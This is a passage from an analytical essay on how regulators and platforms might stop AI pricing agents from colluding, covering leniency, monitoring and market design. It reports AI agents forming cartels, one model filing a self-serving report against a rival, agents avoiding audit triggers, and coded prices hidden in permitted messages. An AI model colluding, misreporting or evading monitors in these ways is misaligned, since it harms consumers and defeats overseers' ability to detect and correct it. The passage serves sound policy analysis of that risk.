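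Lowering an agent's reward assumes the agent is still learning. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation by Chica and colleagues in which Q-learning programs lost reward whenever they charged more than the market average. Collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. Language models could get around this rule by agreeing to raise their prices together, because none would then be above the average.

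The effect of a penalty can also depend on whether the agent is told what it did wrong. Cahyono's penalty for approving unchecked work had much more effect on GPT-6-Luna when a message explained the violation, but the other two models mostly kept approving unchecked work either way. The agents were checking code rather than selling anything, so the result may not apply to markets.

### Leniency for the first to report

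Many competition authorities spare the first cartel member that confesses from punishment. This policy depends heavily on the members distrusting one another and each caring more about its own safety than about loyalty to the cartel.

Suppose each of two colluding sellers expects to earn another 300 if the cartel continues. If neither seller reports the cartel, regators have a 20% chance of finding it and fining each seller 1,000, so each expects to gain 100 by staying silent. The first to report pays no fine and gets a reward of 150. If both report, each has an equal chance of being first.

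| What happens | Seller A | Seller B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reports | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Only A reports | 150 | −1,000 | −850 |
| Both report | −425 | −425 | −850 |

With the reward, a selfish seller reports no matter what it expects the other to do. Without it, being the only one to report would be worth 0, so two sellers that trusted each other would stay silent. Leniency without a reward therefore isn't always enough to break up a cartel.

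Two sellers that aim to maximise their joint profit also stay silent, because any report lowers their total from 200 to −850. Exact copies that each expect the other to make the same choice stay silent too, because each gets 100 if both stay silent and −425 if both report. Leniency therefore fails against the groups that supporters of independence worry about most.

Resetting agents makes the problem worse, because a principal who secretly owns both agents could have them collude, have one report the other, keep the reward, and delete the guilty agent before it pays the penalty. Idowu and colleagues warn of a similar scheme in which agents take turns colluding and reporting.

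Reports may also be false or self-serving. In the vending machine simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol reported Opus 5 only for matching the price Sol had used to break their cartel. Other agents may not think of reporting. None of the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face tried to alert a human, but they also had no official reporting channel and no promise of leniency.

A 2023 proposal by Banerjee rewards undercutting instead of confession. If a seller cuts its price and the others retaliate, the platform makes up the lost revenue. In the three-seller example, this would replace the 60 that an undercutter loses in every later round, so undercutting would be profitable however long the sellers expect to compete. If the rivals know this, they have less reason to retaliate, and the platform may never have to pay. But a seller that cares about joint profit would still refuse to cut its price.

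Leniency is more promising for the people who work with the agents than for the agents themselves. Glad notes that engineers, data scientists and account managers may all be able to see what a pricing system does, while only a few executives know about a traditional cartel. In January 2026, his division paid its first whistleblower reward, $1 million for information about bid-rigging in online car auctions. The usual assumptions behind leniency still hold for employees because they can't escape a prison sentence, whereas an agent could reset itself to avoid punishment.

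### Monitoring and market design

Copying can also help investigators. Idowu and colleagues suggest replaying an episode between agents with some conditions changed, which can't be done with a meeting between two executives. If prices fall when investigators remove the agents' messages, the messages were probably keeping prices high. Replaying an episode requires complete records and the same version of the model, so a platform would need to keep both and stop developers from quietly retiring a model under investigation.

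A monitor's flag alone is poor grounds for punishment. Suppose 1% of 10,000 groups of agents collude, and a monitor catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of honest groups. It would flag 90 colluding groups and 495 honest ones, so only about 15% of the flagged groups would be colluding. Idowu and colleagues therefore recommend closer scrutiny after a weak signal, restrictions after an audit, and sanctions only when confidence is high. They also recommend random audits, because agents can learn to avoid whatever triggers an audit.

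Market design tries to make collusion unprofitable in the first place, for instance by hiding sellers' prices from each other. A cartel that relies on threats needs to notice when a member undercuts it. In a market with n sellers like those in the example, if the others take d rounds to notice, the cartel can hold only when the chance p of another round satisfies

pᵈ ≥ 1 − 1/n

For three sellers, p must be at least 0.67 if they notice after one round, 0.87 after three and 0.97 after twelve. The calculation assumes that sellers can't work out what happened from a sudden drop in their own sales.

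Hiding prices doesn't prevent collusion among sellers that share an objective, because those sellers don't need to watch each other. Mixing in agents built on different models might help. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues that found less collusion among language models when there were more agents and more varied algorithms. But variety doesn't always prevent collusion, since models from three companies agreed on a price floor in the vending machine simulation.

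Competition authorities also rotate their inspectors to keep them from growing too close to the companies they watch, and Idowu and colleagues suggest rotating agents in the same way. Cahyono's results suggest that replacing one agent at a time isn't enough while the reward for colluding remains, because newcomers often learn to collude from the agents that stayed. Wiping every agent's memory works better, but it would also erase anything useful the agents had learned.

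### Recommendations and reports of incidents

In broader recommendations from 2025, Hammond and colleagues ask developers to test models for collusion and other dangerous behaviour in groups, and researchers to develop secure protocols for agents that interact. They also call for work on who is morally and legally responsible for harm that no single AI system caused, and for learning from the regulation of financial markets, where automated traders have interacted for decades. These are mostly requests for research, so they don't settle how to divide liability.

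Existing rules for reporting AI incidents are poorly suited to collusion. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Its definition covers events such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, so a cartel that only raised prices would probably not qualify. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but defines these mainly by harm to health, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

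Neither definition singles out incidents involving several agents, which can be hard for any one company to recognise. For example, three sellers might each see only its own agent charging 16 and making a good profit. A useful duty would require both platforms and developers to report which agents took part, whom they worked for and which models they ran on. Regulators could offer leniency to companies that report early, since a company that expects a fine for every report will be tempted not to look for incidents.

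### When rivals want to cooperate on safety

Strict rules against coordination could also prevent cooperation that protects outsiders. AI companies make this argument. They have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow AI development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A company that delays a model alone may lose customers to a less careful rival, so the companies face a social dilemma of their own.

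An agreement to delay is hard to tell apart from a cartel, because both restrict what customers can buy. Suppose a delay leaves customers worse off by 14. If it also reduces everyone else's expected losses from accidents by 20, it does more good than harm. If it reduces them by only 5, the companies are restricting output and describing this as a safety measure. The agreement could be worded identically in both cases, and the companies would know better than the regulator which one applied.

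Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Another senior American official wanted to hear more about the proposed collaborations before judging them, as Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports.

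Others think the companies don't need an exemption. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that several existing routes leave room for joint safety work, with different degrees of protection and oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of contributors about this, and one of the positions it offered them was that existing law can recognise genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. This is persuasive for sharing information about attacks or test methods, which needn't affect prices or release dates, but less so for a joint slowdown, where limiting output is the whole purpose. A government that thought a slowdown necessary could order one itself, without the companies having to agree on anything.

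The same objection applies to rules for agents. Idowu and colleagues warn that harsh penalties could make agents too cautious to cooperate even when cooperation would help everyone. A ban on messages between agents would stop price-fixing through private channels, but it would also have stopped 45 agents from sharing tools to find security flaws. The RealPage settlement suggests a narrower approach, since it let landlords keep using the software and restricted only certain data and features. A platform could let rival sellers' agents warn each other about fraud or a faulty product but block messages about future prices. It would have to check how agents used the permitted messages, because a warning about a faulty product could also contain a coded price.
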